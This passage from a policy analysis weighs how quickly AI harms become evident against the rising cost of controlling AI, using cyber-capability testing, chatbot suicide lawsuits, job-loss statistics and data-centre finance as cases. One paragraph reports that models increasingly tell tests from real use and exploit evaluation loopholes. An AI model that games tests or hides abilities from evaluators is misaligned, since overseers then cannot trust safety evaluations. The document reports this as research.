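The American government could stop its swine flu programme quickly because the nerve disorder appeared soon after the injection. If the disorder had taken twenty years to develop, the government would have finished vaccinating long before anyone noticed. Similarly, governments can act on a new technology's harm while control is still cheap only if they learn of the harm in time. Suppose that a product becomes costly to control eight years after its launch. If its harm becomes known after three years, governments have five years to act cheaply, but if it becomes known after ten, they have none. They also need time to respond. The first lasting controls on the four chemicals came two to seven years after strong evidence became public.

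Developers and outside testers find some of AI's harms before a system is released, and others emerge from incidents soon afterwards. The slowest to be noticed are social changes that show up only in statistics and have several possible causes.

### Tests before release

On 7 April 2026 the American AI company Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human help. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair their software first.

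Sceptics suspected that Anthropic's report on Mythos was a sales pitch. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes one who complained that outsiders could not evaluate the model and that nobody knew what part humans had played in finding the flaws. But the British government's AI Security Institute did test it, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports a significant improvement over earlier models on simulated multi-step attacks. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a briefing from the policy institute IAPS, urged governments to treat the model as a national security risk.

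The fullest public review is Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which treats finding a flaw and exploiting it as separate skills. To measure exploitation, the research group combined about fifteen tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 3 to 13 months.

The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. Among 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142 per cent above the 2025 level in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models, so organisations were searching much harder, and the increase does not necessarily mean that the models had become better at finding flaws. In curl, heavily audited software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one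 minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

Testing therefore established a dangerous ability before general release. Mansfield Clark also warned about lead before the first sale, but General Motors had no experimental data with which to answer him. Testing did not establish how much damage attackers would have done with Mythos Preview, however. That depends on how quickly software companies could have repaired the flaws, and because Anthropic restricted access, nobody will ever observe what would have happened under a general release. Unnecessary bans on chemicals are hard to identify for the same reason.

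Tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) warn in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so testers could miss dangerous abilities. They report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. These companies accepted the burden of proof, which Ethyl's president had tried to place on critics in 1925.

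### Incidents after release

Laboratory tests reveal little about what happens when hundreds of millions of people confide in a chatbot. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a sixteen-year-old Californian who had died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. They allege that the chatbot encouraged his suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. Seven more private suits followed in November, four over deaths by suicide and three by users who allege that ChatGPT reinforced their delusions. OpenAI denies that it caused Raine's death and says that ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than a hundred times. It introduced parental controls in September 2025.

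The first of these suits came two years and nine months after ChatGPT opened to the public in November 2022. The alleged harms happened earlier. Users and bereaved families sued once they thought their evidence was good enough to take to court.

Chatbot conversations leave a written record, so in one respect the evidence is better than anything the people who investigated lead had. But a transcript can't show what the user would have done without the chatbot, or how common the harm is. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week. The World Health Organization puts the worldwide suicide rate at roughly 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 63,000 of those users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect. Lawyers could find distressing transcripts whether chatbots raised the rate by 5 per cent, causing about 3,000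 extra deaths a year, or lowered it by 5 per cent, preventing as many.

Researchers would have to compare chatbot users with similar people who do not use chatbots to tell these possibilities apart. Laws that make developers report serious incidents provide only part of the data needed for this comparison. Data on other harms are also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases of people using AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate imagery, but little systematic data on how common or severe these harms are.

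### Slow changes with disputed causes

People who are never hired have no incident to report. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, a labour-market research group, and RAISE US, a nonprofit that helps American workers adapt to AI, published an estimate of how many such people there might be. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that the United States had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the roughly 33.4 million it would have had if white-collar employment had kept to its 2005–2019 path. White-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy had added 4.4 million jobs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job postings at entry level was 3 to 8 per cent below its 2021–2026 average, while across the broader economy it had hardly changed.

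The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as other possible causes. Boak (2026), in *AI is plowing through the workplace*, lists Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation among RAISE US's partners. Unlike Ethyl, which paid for research that cleared its product, these companies are supporting a group that partly blames theirs in its research. Still, a company that sells AI may not mind people hearing that AI can do an office worker's job.

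The size of the gap depends heavily on the baseline. Levanon, Burning Glass's chief economist, had earlier estimated in *Three Million Missing Jobs* that it was twice as large, at 3 million jobs, or 8 per cent. Levanon used a different set of industries and assumed they would keep growing at their 2015–2019 rate of 1.9 per cent a year. A shortfall of that size implies that these industries should have had about 37.5 million jobs by early 2026 and actually had 34.5 million. If their normal growth rate were 1.4 per cent, the expected figure would be about 36.4 million and the gap 1.9 million, more than a third smaller.

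Levanon argues that the gap would narrow if the disturbance were temporary, but it is widening. However, the gap between a line that rises by 1.9 per cent a year and any industry that grows more slowly will widen, whatever the reason for the slower growth. The widening therefore shows that the slowdown has lasted, but not what caused it.

Monthly figures are too erratic to settle the matter. On Levanon's trend, these industries need about 60,000 new jobs a month to keep the gap from growing. Professional and business services alone added about 70,000 in October, according to Marketplace's *Latest jobs report shows a white-collar hiring turnaround* (2026). In November, employers across the economy cut 6,000 jobs when forecasters had expected a gain of 90,000, yet unemployment fell to 4 per cent, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*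 (2026).

To attribute the gap to AI, researchers would need to compare employers that differ in their use of AI and in little else. Suppose insurers that adopted AI in 2023 cut their junior hiring from 100 people a year to 70, while similar insurers without AI cut theirs from 100 to 85. Interest rates affected both groups, so only the adopters' extra cut of 15 people would count as an effect of AI. The result would be more convincing if both groups had hired at the same pace before 2023 and the heaviest users of AI had made the deepest cuts. But the estimate would still be too low if the adopters took customers from the other insurers, because some of the cuts at those insurers would then also be due to AI.

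Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, made a similar comparison for the asset manager Apollo, but between occupations instead of employers. They used records of what people do with Claude to identify the most exposed of 321 occupations, and followed all of them from 2015 to 2025. After 2023, real wage growth in the exposed occupations declined by 6.7 per cent, but Edlich and Slok detected no effect on employment. The wage losses were concentrated among low-paid workers, which fits poorly with the idea that office jobs are missing. The result does not rule that idea out, because the records cover only one company's models.

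Other economists are also divided. According to McKinsey, economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York blame remote work for much of the rise in young graduates' unemployment, because novices are harder to train at a distance. Yale's Budget Lab sees no clear effect of AI on the economy as a whole, but thinks the growing gap between younger and older graduates is consistent with AI affecting early careers. AI could account for most of that gap or very little of it.

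Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, argues that such difficulties are normal because many of AI's harms arise from interactions between models, firms, markets and rules. The paper includes no measurements, but hiring fits the description, since no single model caused a manager to leave a post empty.

In *The Science Fiction Science Method*, Rahwan, Shariff and Bonnefon (2025) propose looking for a technology's social harms before it exists by putting volunteers into simulations of it. They suggest that a mock social network might have revealed how readily people compare themselves with those who seem better off. They admit that volunteers may behave differently from real users. The method also seems better suited to detecting individual reactions that occur within an afternoon than changes in a labour market.

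### Four years of evidence against forty

These delays are short compared with those in the chemical cases, in which strong public evidence came 37 to 54 years after the first sale. Testers found Mythos Preview's hacking ability before general release, and the report on missing jobs appeared four years after ChatGPT's release.

Even perfect reporting could not have removed the delay in discovering asbestos's harms, because people who breathe in its fibres can develop mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, typically 20 to 50 years later. Britain banned the last forms of asbestos in 1999, and two decades later more than 2,000 people a year were still dying of the disease. But mesothelioma is very rare in people who have never encountered asbestos, so once cases appeared, doctors could trace them to it. If AI weakens hiring, the effect can show up in statistics within a year or two,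 but weak hiring has many causes, and an unfilled vacancy alone doesn't show whether AI is the reason.

The comparison is also biased in AI's favour, because a technology that has been in wide use for four years can only have revealed harms that take less than four years to appear. In 1927, four years after leaded petrol went on sale, an observer who knew about the deaths at Bayway might reasonably have concluded that its harms came to light quickly. Some of AI's harms could take as long to appear as the slower harms of leaded petrol did. If firms are now training too few junior lawyers and accountants, the shortage of experienced ones may not be obvious until about 2040.

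### Evidence that goes out of date

Tetraethyl lead was the same compound in 1965 as in 1923, so new research on it applied to every gallon of leaded petrol ever sold. AI models change quickly. Epoch AI published its review nine weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and by then Anthropic had released a modestly better successor, Mythos 5. Some of the earlier scepticism came from tests of an unfinished version that was about as good at hacking as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Other tests had become so easy for both models that the results could not show the difference between them.

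Broader reviews have the same problem. Fox points out in *5 Takes on Mythos* that the International AI Safety Report discussed AI hacking in largely hypothetical terms in 2025 and described real attacks in its 2026 edition. That edition came out two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

Making rules takes longer than conducting reviews. Suppose a study takes one year, the resulting law takes two more, and developers replace their models every six months. By the time the law takes effect, the models on sale will be six generations newer than the one studied.

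Some evidence stays valid for longer, though. If an old model could write a working attack, its successors almost certainly can too, but a finding that a model could not do something may be out of date within months. Evidence of faulty behaviour can also go out of date, because developers can correct the fault. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT responds to a distressed teenager, so an old transcript may support a claim for damages without showing that the current version is dangerous. Findings about people, such as how readily children trust a friendly machine, probably stay valid longest.

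### Acting on incomplete evidence

Policymakers face what Bengio and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma", because AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The Collingridge dilemma is mainly about entrenched technologies, but rules can become entrenched too, because replacing a rule is expensive once firms have hired compliance staff and designed products around it. The International AI Safety Report recommends no particular policy. To ease the dilemma, it separates risks that have already caused documented harm from more uncertain ones and identifies where data are missing.

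Critics of early regulation answer that speculative harms are a poor basis for rules, because people can imagine any number of harms, while a rule burdens real users immediately. It is also hard to tell whether such a rule has worked. If the harm never appears, supporters will credit the rule and opponents will say that there was never any danger. The AI industry can cite a false alarm of its own. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, and when it released the model that November, it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Linford (2026) reports in *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, now says the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI. But a person could share his view about how much harm to tolerate and still want rules that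 rest on weak evidence.

The critics' argument is strong when a predicted harm depends on a long chain of guesses. It is much weaker for Mythos Preview, because both Anthropic and a government institute had measured the dangerous ability. The critics also assume that proof of slow harms will arrive if people wait, but it may not if nobody is collecting the data.

### Signs that a harm is being missed

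If nobody has found a harm, there may be none, or nobody may have been able to see it. One reason to suspect the second is that developers hold most of the data, as 3M and DuPont did with PFAS. OpenAI has ChatGPT's conversations, so outside researchers cannot count how many users in distress the chatbot helped or harmed. Edlich and Slok could carry out their study only because Anthropic publishes data on how people use its models. Rahwan and colleagues note that technology companies have few incentives to publish behavioural research. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a statement of points on which AI researchers agree, recommends that policymakers set up reporting by leading developers that would give outsiders evidence.

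Another warning sign is independent testers losing access to models. In 2026 the US government asked American developers to withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that it had dropped the request by October. While such a request is in force, a lack of alarming results from the institute is not evidence that new models are safe.

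A missing baseline is the hardest gap to fill. Official statistics are often designed around older kinds of work, and Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* finds that they can be poor at capturing the jobs that new technologies create. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Monroe, 2026) maps what US agencies collect about AI at work. Agencies can add questions to their surveys, but they can't go back and survey workers in 2021.

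Researchers also need a comparison group of people who have not used the technology. Kehoe's studies of lead went wrong because they lacked such a group. Chatbots are making it similarly difficult to study how they affect children's writing or friendships. Researchers can still find children who have never used one, but there will probably be fewer each year, and those who remain may differ from other children in ways that distort the comparison.

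## Estimating what AI investment adds to the cost of control

How long governments can reasonably wait for better evidence depends on how fast the cost of acting rises, and much of that rise comes from investment. If a government stops a data centre before construction starts, the country loses the gains the centre would have brought, whereas stopping it after it is finished also wastes the money spent building it.

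### What the largest firms are spending

Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, which for AI are mainly data centres, chips and power supply. Five American companies do most of this spending: Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026), a Brookings Institution paper, reports that their combined capital expenditure rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to about $155 billion in 2022, the year ChatGPT appeared, and to more than $400 billion in 2025. The paper projects more than $800 billion for 2026, which is roughly 2.5 per cent of American GDP and would, for the first time, exceed the five companies' combined cash flow from operations.

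Forecasts of this spending have tended to be too low. In February, *Without AI spending, U.S. corporate investment in equipment would be negative* (Edwards, 2026) reported about $646 billion for 2026. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an investment publication, reports that companies raised their spending plans by 131 per cent between May 2025 and May 2026. It expects growth to slow from about 76 per cent in 2026. If growth slowed to half that rate, the five companies would still spend about $1.1 trillion in 2027. The publication also doubts that their own cash will cover their spending after 2027.

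The totals are an imperfect measure of investment in AI. Economists at the US Federal Reserve point out in the note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) that company accounts mix AI with other purchases of property and equipment, such as Amazon's warehouses. The accounts also leave out much of what the companies lease, and the companies are leasing more.

Van Nieuwerburgh therefore starts from physical capacity, measured by the power a data centre draws. A 200-megawatt campus for training AI costs about $8.2 billion, with $2.2 billion for the building, $0.4 billion for power infrastructure and $5.6 billion for computing equipment. At that rate, a gigawatt (1,000 megawatts) costs $41 billion. In the paper's central scenario, American firms complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and have more under way. They spend $10.3 trillion on this between 2025 and 2032, an average of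 3.63 per cent of GDP a year.

That would be a larger share than any of the great American building booms took, including canals, railways, electrification and motorways. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* (2026) cites the paper's figures of 2.24 per cent of GDP a year for railways from 1870 to 1890 and 1.10 per cent for telecoms from 1996 to 2003. The article also reports Van Nieuwerburgh's reservations that the historical figures were compiled on different bases and that the railway figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

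That omission matters because chips are to a data centre roughly what locomotives are to a railway, and they make up two-thirds of the AI figure. Without computing equipment, the AI buildout would take about 1.15 per cent of GDP a year, half the share that went into railway track and stations. The comparison also sets a projection against a historical record. If firms completed half of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects, the full AI share would be about 1.8 per cent, again below the railways. The estimates are still changing as well. In a draft from March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh put AI at 2.8 per cent and telecoms at 0.8. AI investment is on the scale of the railway boom, but whether it is larger depends on what one counts.

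### How much of American growth comes from AI

Officials sometimes cite AI's contribution to growth as a reason not to regulate it, but estimates of that contribution vary widely. "We'd basically be in a recession right now without data centers," Van Nieuwerburgh told Columbia Business School. According to the March draft, AI infrastructure accounted for essentially all American growth in the last quarter of 2025. Harvard economist Jason Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92 per cent of growth in the first half of that year. Gizmodo reports that Jan Hatzius, chief economist of Goldman Sachs, put the contribution of AI investment in 2025 at "basically zero".

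Most of the disagreement is about imports. If a company spends $100 million on a data centre, including $70 million on servers made in Taiwan, statisticians add $100 million to American investment and subtract $70 million for imports, so GDP rises by $30 million. Tom's Hardware cites an estimate that up to three-quarters of the cost of an AI data centre is spent on computing components, and that most of this money goes abroad.

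Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve economists' calculations. In the last quarter of 2025, when AI supposedly supplied all the growth, AI-related spending added about 0.75 percentage points to annualised growth before imports are subtracted and 0.14 points after. In the first quarter of 2026, the economy grew at an annual rate of 2.1 per cent, and AI added 0.73 points after imports, or about a third of the total. Ignoring the 0.45 points subtracted for imported computers would raise AI's share to 56 per cent, so a claim that AI supplies half of American growth can be correct for spending before imports are subtracted but wrong for GDP.

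Knightley's analysis for the bank ING, *How much is AI contributing to US economic growth?*, gets a similar result for the year to the second quarter of 2026. Technology investment accounts for 50 per cent of growth on the broadest definition and 36 per cent on a narrower one that subtracts imports. Even the lower figure includes ordinary office computers and software. However, Econbrowser's *“Core GDP” and AI Related Imports and Investment Contribution to GDP* (2026) finds that investment and imports roughly cancelled out in every recent quarter except the second quarter of 2026. A third of growth is therefore near the top of the plausible range for investment's contribution.

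Stock market gains push the figure back up. Since ChatGPT's release, American households' financial assets have risen from $109 trillion to $142 trillion, and people who feel richer spend more. Knightley assumes that they spend 1.5 cents of each extra dollar, or about $500 billion (0.44 per cent of GDP) over three and a half years. This calculation counts the spending only once. If people spent 1.5 cents per extra dollar every year while the wealth lasted, the effect would be more than three times as large.

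Econbrowser estimates that GDP growth would be about two-thirds of a percentage point lower if household wealth merely stopped growing in 2026. If AI were responsible for the entire rise in household wealth, adding this effect to the 0.73 points from investment would attribute two-thirds of American growth in early 2026 to AI, close to the larger claims. But share prices also rise for other reasons, so AI's contribution is probably smaller.

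These figures add up spending, some of which would otherwise have gone elsewhere, so none of them measures what the country would lose by restricting AI. Knightley notes that business investment outside technology fell year on year for six quarters in a row and suspects that AI crowded it out. A halt to construction would also cut imports, so foreign chipmakers would bear much of the loss in sales. The effect on share prices might well damage the American economy more than the halt in construction itself.

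### Who would bear the loss

When the five companies paid for data centres out of their own profits, a reversal would have hurt mainly their shareholders, but they are now turning to outside investors. Van Nieuwerburgh's March draft quotes Morgan Stanley's estimate that these investors will supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion the companies need for computing between 2025 and 2028. About $800 billion would come from private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks.

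Meta financed its Hyperion data centre with such a deal. The project costs about $30 billion for two gigawatts, which seems to exclude most of the chips. Meta sold 80 per cent of it to Blue Owl, a private credit firm, for about $2.5 billion, and in October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion. Debt therefore covers 90 per cent of the cost, so if the campus lost a tenth of its value, the owners' stake would be wiped out.

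The lenders want steady payments until 2049, while Meta wants to be able to leave if technology changes. So Meta has taken five leases of four years each, starting in 2029, and can leave at each renewal. If it does, the owners sell the campus, and Meta pays any shortfall below a guaranteed price. If a new law made the campus hard to use, and Meta left in 2033 and the campus sold for $15 billion against a guarantee of $24 billion, Meta would owe $9 billion. Under American accounting rules, neither the future rent nor the guarantee appears on Meta's balance sheet today. The rating agency Moody's found that the large cloud companies had about $970 billion in lease commitments, of which $660 billion was off their balance sheets.

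A regulator would have trouble finding out what a restriction would do to lenders. *How AI Debt Financing Impacts Duration Supply and Interest Rates* (De Vere, Ramaswamy and Searls, 2026), published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, suggests watching whether AI borrowers crowd banks out of the market for long-term bonds. PREA Quarterly (2026), a property investors' journal, reports that Arun, an early critic of data centre finance, now worries less about many loans falling due at once, because developers have been able to sell bonds. Arun still worries about the small number of tenants and about debts that outlast the equipment.

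Public listings spread the exposure to more people. Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026. Investors paid about $81 billion, and the company was worth roughly $1.75 trillion by the end of the day, the Associated Press reported in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). If a strict law halved that value, shareholders would lose $875 billion on paper. By Knightley's rule, they would cut their spending by 1.5 cents for each dollar lost, or about $13 billion in total, which is tiny in an economy of more than $30 trillion. A general fall in technology shares would reduce spending by much more.

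Adding all these losses to the control cost would count much of the same loss more than once. When a campus closes, the country loses the services it would have provided, and the losses of Meta, Blue Owl and the bondholders are mostly that same loss divided among them. Financing adds a separate cost if lenders fail and stop lending to sound businesses. It also changes who objects to a restriction, since a pension fund that holds data centre bonds has a reason to oppose one even if nobody in the fund uses AI.

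### Why money already spent raises the bar

Suppose a project costs 100 to build and yields services worth 120 after running costs. Stopping it before it is built saves 100 and gives up 120, so stopping is right if the harm it would do exceeds 20. Once it is built, the 100 is a sunk cost, so stopping gives up 120 and saves nothing, and is right only if the harm exceeds 120. When the asset wears out and the owner must pay another 100 to continue, the threshold returns to 20.

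| Stage | Cost that stopping would avoid | Services that stopping would give up | Stopping is right if harm exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before building | 100 | 120 | 20 |
| Half built | 50 | 120 | 70 |
| Just finished | 0 | 120 | 120 |
| Just finished, but worth 40 in another use | 0 | 80 | 80 |
| Worn out and due for replacement | 100 | 120 | 20 |

Suppose the harm is 60. A government that knew this at the planning stage should have stopped the project, but one that learns it a year after the opening should let the project run, because the remaining services are worth more than the harm. This is not the sunk-cost fallacy, in which people carry on merely because they have already paid. Investment can therefore make it sensible to keep a project that was a mistake to start.

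The threshold stays high until the asset has to be replaced, so the length of an asset's life matters a great deal. Halfway through that life, services worth only 60 remain, but only half the harm remains too, so stopping is still wrong unless the harm over a full lifetime would exceed 120.

### Chips, buildings and power plants

Chips have the shortest lives. The large cloud companies generally write off their servers over five or six years, whereas a building or a gas-fired power plant can last for decades. Hyperion's contracts reflect this difference. The debt runs for more than twenty years, but the tenant insisted on a chance to leave every four. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that firms are starting to borrow against AI chips as airlines do against aircraft, but that chips become obsolete sooner and are riskier collateral.

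Most of the money spent on a campus goes on chips, which wear out before the building does. Suppose that the chips in an $8.2 billion campus last five years and that the building and its power supply last twenty. Over those twenty years the owner spends $22.4 billion on four sets of chips and $2.6 billion on everything else, so chips take about 90 per cent of the total. In the earlier example, each five-year round then costs 90 for chips and 10 for a share of the building. When the chips wear out, the building remains, and the owner can get another 120 of services by spending only 90 on new chips. The threshold therefore falls to 30, which is slightly above the original 20 and far below 120.

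AI owners have to decide again every few years whether to invest in new chips, and a rule that applied only to replacement chips would waste little of what they had already spent. Governments never get this opportunity with an irrigation dam.

The opening is still years away for most of today's chips, however. If owners replace chips after five years, the chips due for replacement in 2027 were bought in 2022, when the five companies spent $155 billion on assets of all kinds. The much larger purchases of 2026 won't be due until about 2031. Because spending has grown so fast, most of the equipment now in use is nearly new, so its threshold is close to the highest level. Owners can also keep old chips running if a rule makes new ones hard to get.

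Reuse lowers the threshold for some assets more than for others. A gas-fired power plant can supply homes and factories if the data centre next to it closes. The data centre is more specialised. A rack of current AI servers draws well over 100 kilowatts, compared with 5 to 10 for a traditional rack, and increasingly needs liquid cooling. A single owner could sell its chips to another AI company, but if a law restricted every owner, they would all be selling at the same time to few buyers.

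### Capacity that nobody has built

Much of the projected investment is still at the lowest threshold. In March 2026, Van Nieuwerburgh put American data centre capacity at about 50 gigawatts, with another 36 under construction and a planned increase of up to 200 by 2032. Even if the 200 includes the 36, builders had not started on about four-fifths of the planned increase. At $41 billion a gigawatt, firms had yet to invest about $6.7 trillion.

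In the September version, which covers a longer list of proposals, firms complete 183 gigawatts by 2032 and another 117 later, and never finish the remaining 227. A government could forbid that last group, 43 per cent of the total, at almost no cost but with almost no effect. To have more effect, it would have to identify the projects that would otherwise go ahead.

Cancelling unbuilt data centres costs less than closing them after they open, but it is still expensive. If the ratio of 120 to 100 held for the whole $6.7 trillion, cancelling that investment would sacrifice a net benefit of about $1.3 trillion. Closing the same data centres just after they opened would sacrifice services worth about $8 trillion. On some sites, firms have also already bought land, ordered equipment and signed leases. A cancelled lease can ruin a developer, but for the country as a whole much of that loss is a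 transfer, because the steel, labour and chips are still available for other uses.

The unbuilt share shrinks every year. Completing 183 gigawatts over eight years means adding about 23 a year, at an annual cost of more than $900 billion. Sunk costs would build up much faster than they did for Ethyl's customers in the 1920s, although the chips will also wear out much sooner than the roads and towns that grew up around the car.

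### Whether demand forecasts fulfil themselves

The planned capacity depends on forecasts of demand, which may be self-fulfilling through Collingridge's hedging circle. For a power company, a shortage would cause blackouts and public anger, while a surplus would only cost money, so the company hedges by building enough plants for high demand. If demand then falls short, expensive plants stand idle, and the company tries to find customers for them, perhaps by cutting prices or promoting electric heating. Demand rises to meet the supply, the forecast looks correct, and the planners use the same method next time without learning that the country could have managed with less.

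The first step appears in planning for data centres, since Van Nieuwerburgh expects developers to abandon 43 per cent of the capacity they have proposed. A utility that planned for all of it would build far too much. According to IEEE ComSoc's *AI Data Center Boom Carries Huge Default and Demand Risks*, Dominion, Virginia's largest utility, has contracts for 40 gigawatts of additional capacity for data centres. That is more than a fifth of what Van Nieuwerburgh expects the whole country to complete by 2032. Virginia already has an unusual concentration of data centres, so the figure may be less excessive than it looks, but it could still be much too high.

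There is so far no evidence for the last step, in which surplus supply creates demand. Power is scarce, and access to it limits where firms can build. Cheaper electricity would also do little to increase the use of AI. A one-gigawatt campus running all year uses about 8.8 million megawatt-hours. At an assumed $70 per megawatt-hour, that costs about $0.6 billion, compared with $5.6 billion a year for the chips if they last five years. Halving the price of electricity would therefore cut the campus's yearly cost by less than 5 per cent.

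A surplus could still attract data centres, because it would let them connect quickly and developers now wait years for a connection. In June 2026 the federal energy regulator approved a reform intended to shorten the wait to about 90 days, according to AEI, a Washington think tank. AEI says new power plants and transmission lines will still take much longer. Faster connections should weaken the hedging circle, because a utility that can respond quickly has less need to guess. But as long as plants take years to build, someone has to forecast demand, and if the forecast is too high, other customers may pay for the surplus.

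The circle may describe computing better than it describes electricity. An idle chip loses value every month, so a company with too many has good reason to offer cheap or free AI until people find uses for it, and some of those uses will become habits. But forecasts of demand don't always fulfil themselves in time to save the investors. American telecoms companies also built far ahead of demand, and when the industry crashed in 2002, less than 3 per cent of fibre-optic lines were in use.

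### Few owners, many possible users

The size of the investment can also make control easier. Five companies account for most of the spending, so a government can summon all their chief executives to one meeting. A 200-megawatt data center campus holds about 1,170 racks of AI servers and uses as much electricity as 170,000 American homes. It needs its own substations and high-voltage lines, so nobody can build one in secret or move it abroad quickly. A handful of manufacturers make most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan is the most important.

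The chemical cases partly support this argument. Governments removed lead from petrol by regulating refiners, without having to persuade every motorist, and the CFC phase-out needed the cooperation of a few large producers such as DuPont. But Ethyl was also a single company, and its funding shaped research on lead for decades. Having few owners makes a rule easier to enforce but may make it harder to adopt, because each owner has a great deal to lose and can afford to fight it.

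More seriously, the same ability soon needs much less equipment. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a task that costs $10,000 now will cost about $770 in a year, $59 in two years and less than $5 in three. Some costs have fallen even faster. Scoring 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later it cost 0.04 cents, a 750-fold drop.

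These are the costs of using a model. Training one is a separate expense, so a government that controls the large sites can still influence who trains the most advanced models. But that influence does not extend to an open-weight model, because its developer has published the parameters for anyone to copy and cannot recall them. Other users need only enough equipment to run the model, and the cost of running it is falling.

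The control that large sites provide therefore depends on the type of harm. Serving hundreds of millions of people takes enormous computing power, so regulating a few big owners could remain effective for years if the harm depends on how many people confide in chatbots or how many employers stop hiring juniors. It would do much less about harm that one person can cause with a fixed level of AI capability. An attacker who cannot afford $10,000 to find a way into a hospital's computers in 2026 may be able to do it for $59 in 2028, without a new data centre.

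## Measuring dependence by what happens when AI is withdrawn

Cheaper AI helps attackers, but it also helps ordinary users, who can switch models more easily when several cheap ones do the same job. Dependence is what users would still lose from a restriction after switching to the best available substitute, and investment figures don't measure that loss.

### Why use is not dependence

Surveys of AI record how much people use it, so they can overstate or understate how much people depend on it. A hospital may run its emergency generator for only three hours a year but lose patients without it. Daily use can also involve little dependence, as when an office worker uses the same brand of pen every day but loses nothing when the shop stops selling it.

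Estimates of how much AI is used also differ. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that 17 to 20 per cent of American businesses used AI between December 2025 and May 2026. By December 2026 the share was about a quarter, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math*. Large firms use AI more than small ones, so counting firms understates how many people work with it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), which draws on the same Census survey, finds that 18 per cent of firms used AI, or 32 per cent when firms are weighted by number of employees. Individuals report still more use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) cites a November 2025 survey in which about 41 per cent of people used generative AI for work. Some of them presumably use chatbots that their employers have not officially adopted.

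Most American employees who use AI at work don't use it every day. In August 2026, according to Gallup, 53 per cent of employees used AI in their jobs at least a few times a year, 32 per cent at least a few times a week, and 16 per cent daily. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, points out that the term "user" covers both a business whose workers need AI to make what it sells and one that has only automated its customer service, though the two clearly use AI in different ways.

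Questions about benefits come closer to measuring dependence. In May 2026, 65 per cent of employees at organisations that had introduced AI told Gallup that it had improved their productivity, and 17 per cent called the effect extremely positive. A smaller share of companies reported any effect on operating profit, flat at 37 per cent in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*. But neither Gallup nor McKinsey asked what would happen without AI. An employee who saves an hour a week with one chatbot might save 55 minutes with another, and so depend little on the first.

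### One model, one supplier or all of AI

A translator might finish 20 pages a day with a favourite model, 19 with an older model from the same supplier, 18 with a competitor's model, and 8 with no AI at all. The translator would lose one page a day if the favourite model disappeared, two if its supplier closed, and twelve if all AI disappeared.

People who argue about restrictions often confuse the loss from withdrawing one model with the loss from withdrawing all AI. An opponent of withdrawing one model may cite the twelve pages, although the translator would lose only one. A supporter may conclude that society could do without AI because users hardly noticed when one model vanished, but those users got by on other AI.

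Almost all the evidence comes from partial withdrawals of AI. Italy blocked one chatbot in 2023, the American government forced two models offline in June 2026, and the Pentagon set out to drop one supplier. No government has yet withdrawn all AI from a country that used it widely.

### Italy's ChatGPT ban of 2023

On 20 March 2023 OpenAI discovered a security flaw that had let some ChatGPT users see other people's chat histories and personal information. Italy's data protection authority decided that the company was breaking privacy law, and on 31 March OpenAI blocked access from Italian internet addresses. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding age checks and a way for people to object to the use of their data in training. Because the ban was unexpected, economists could use it to compare how work changed in Italy and in neighbouring countries over the same days, a method called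 difference-in-differences.

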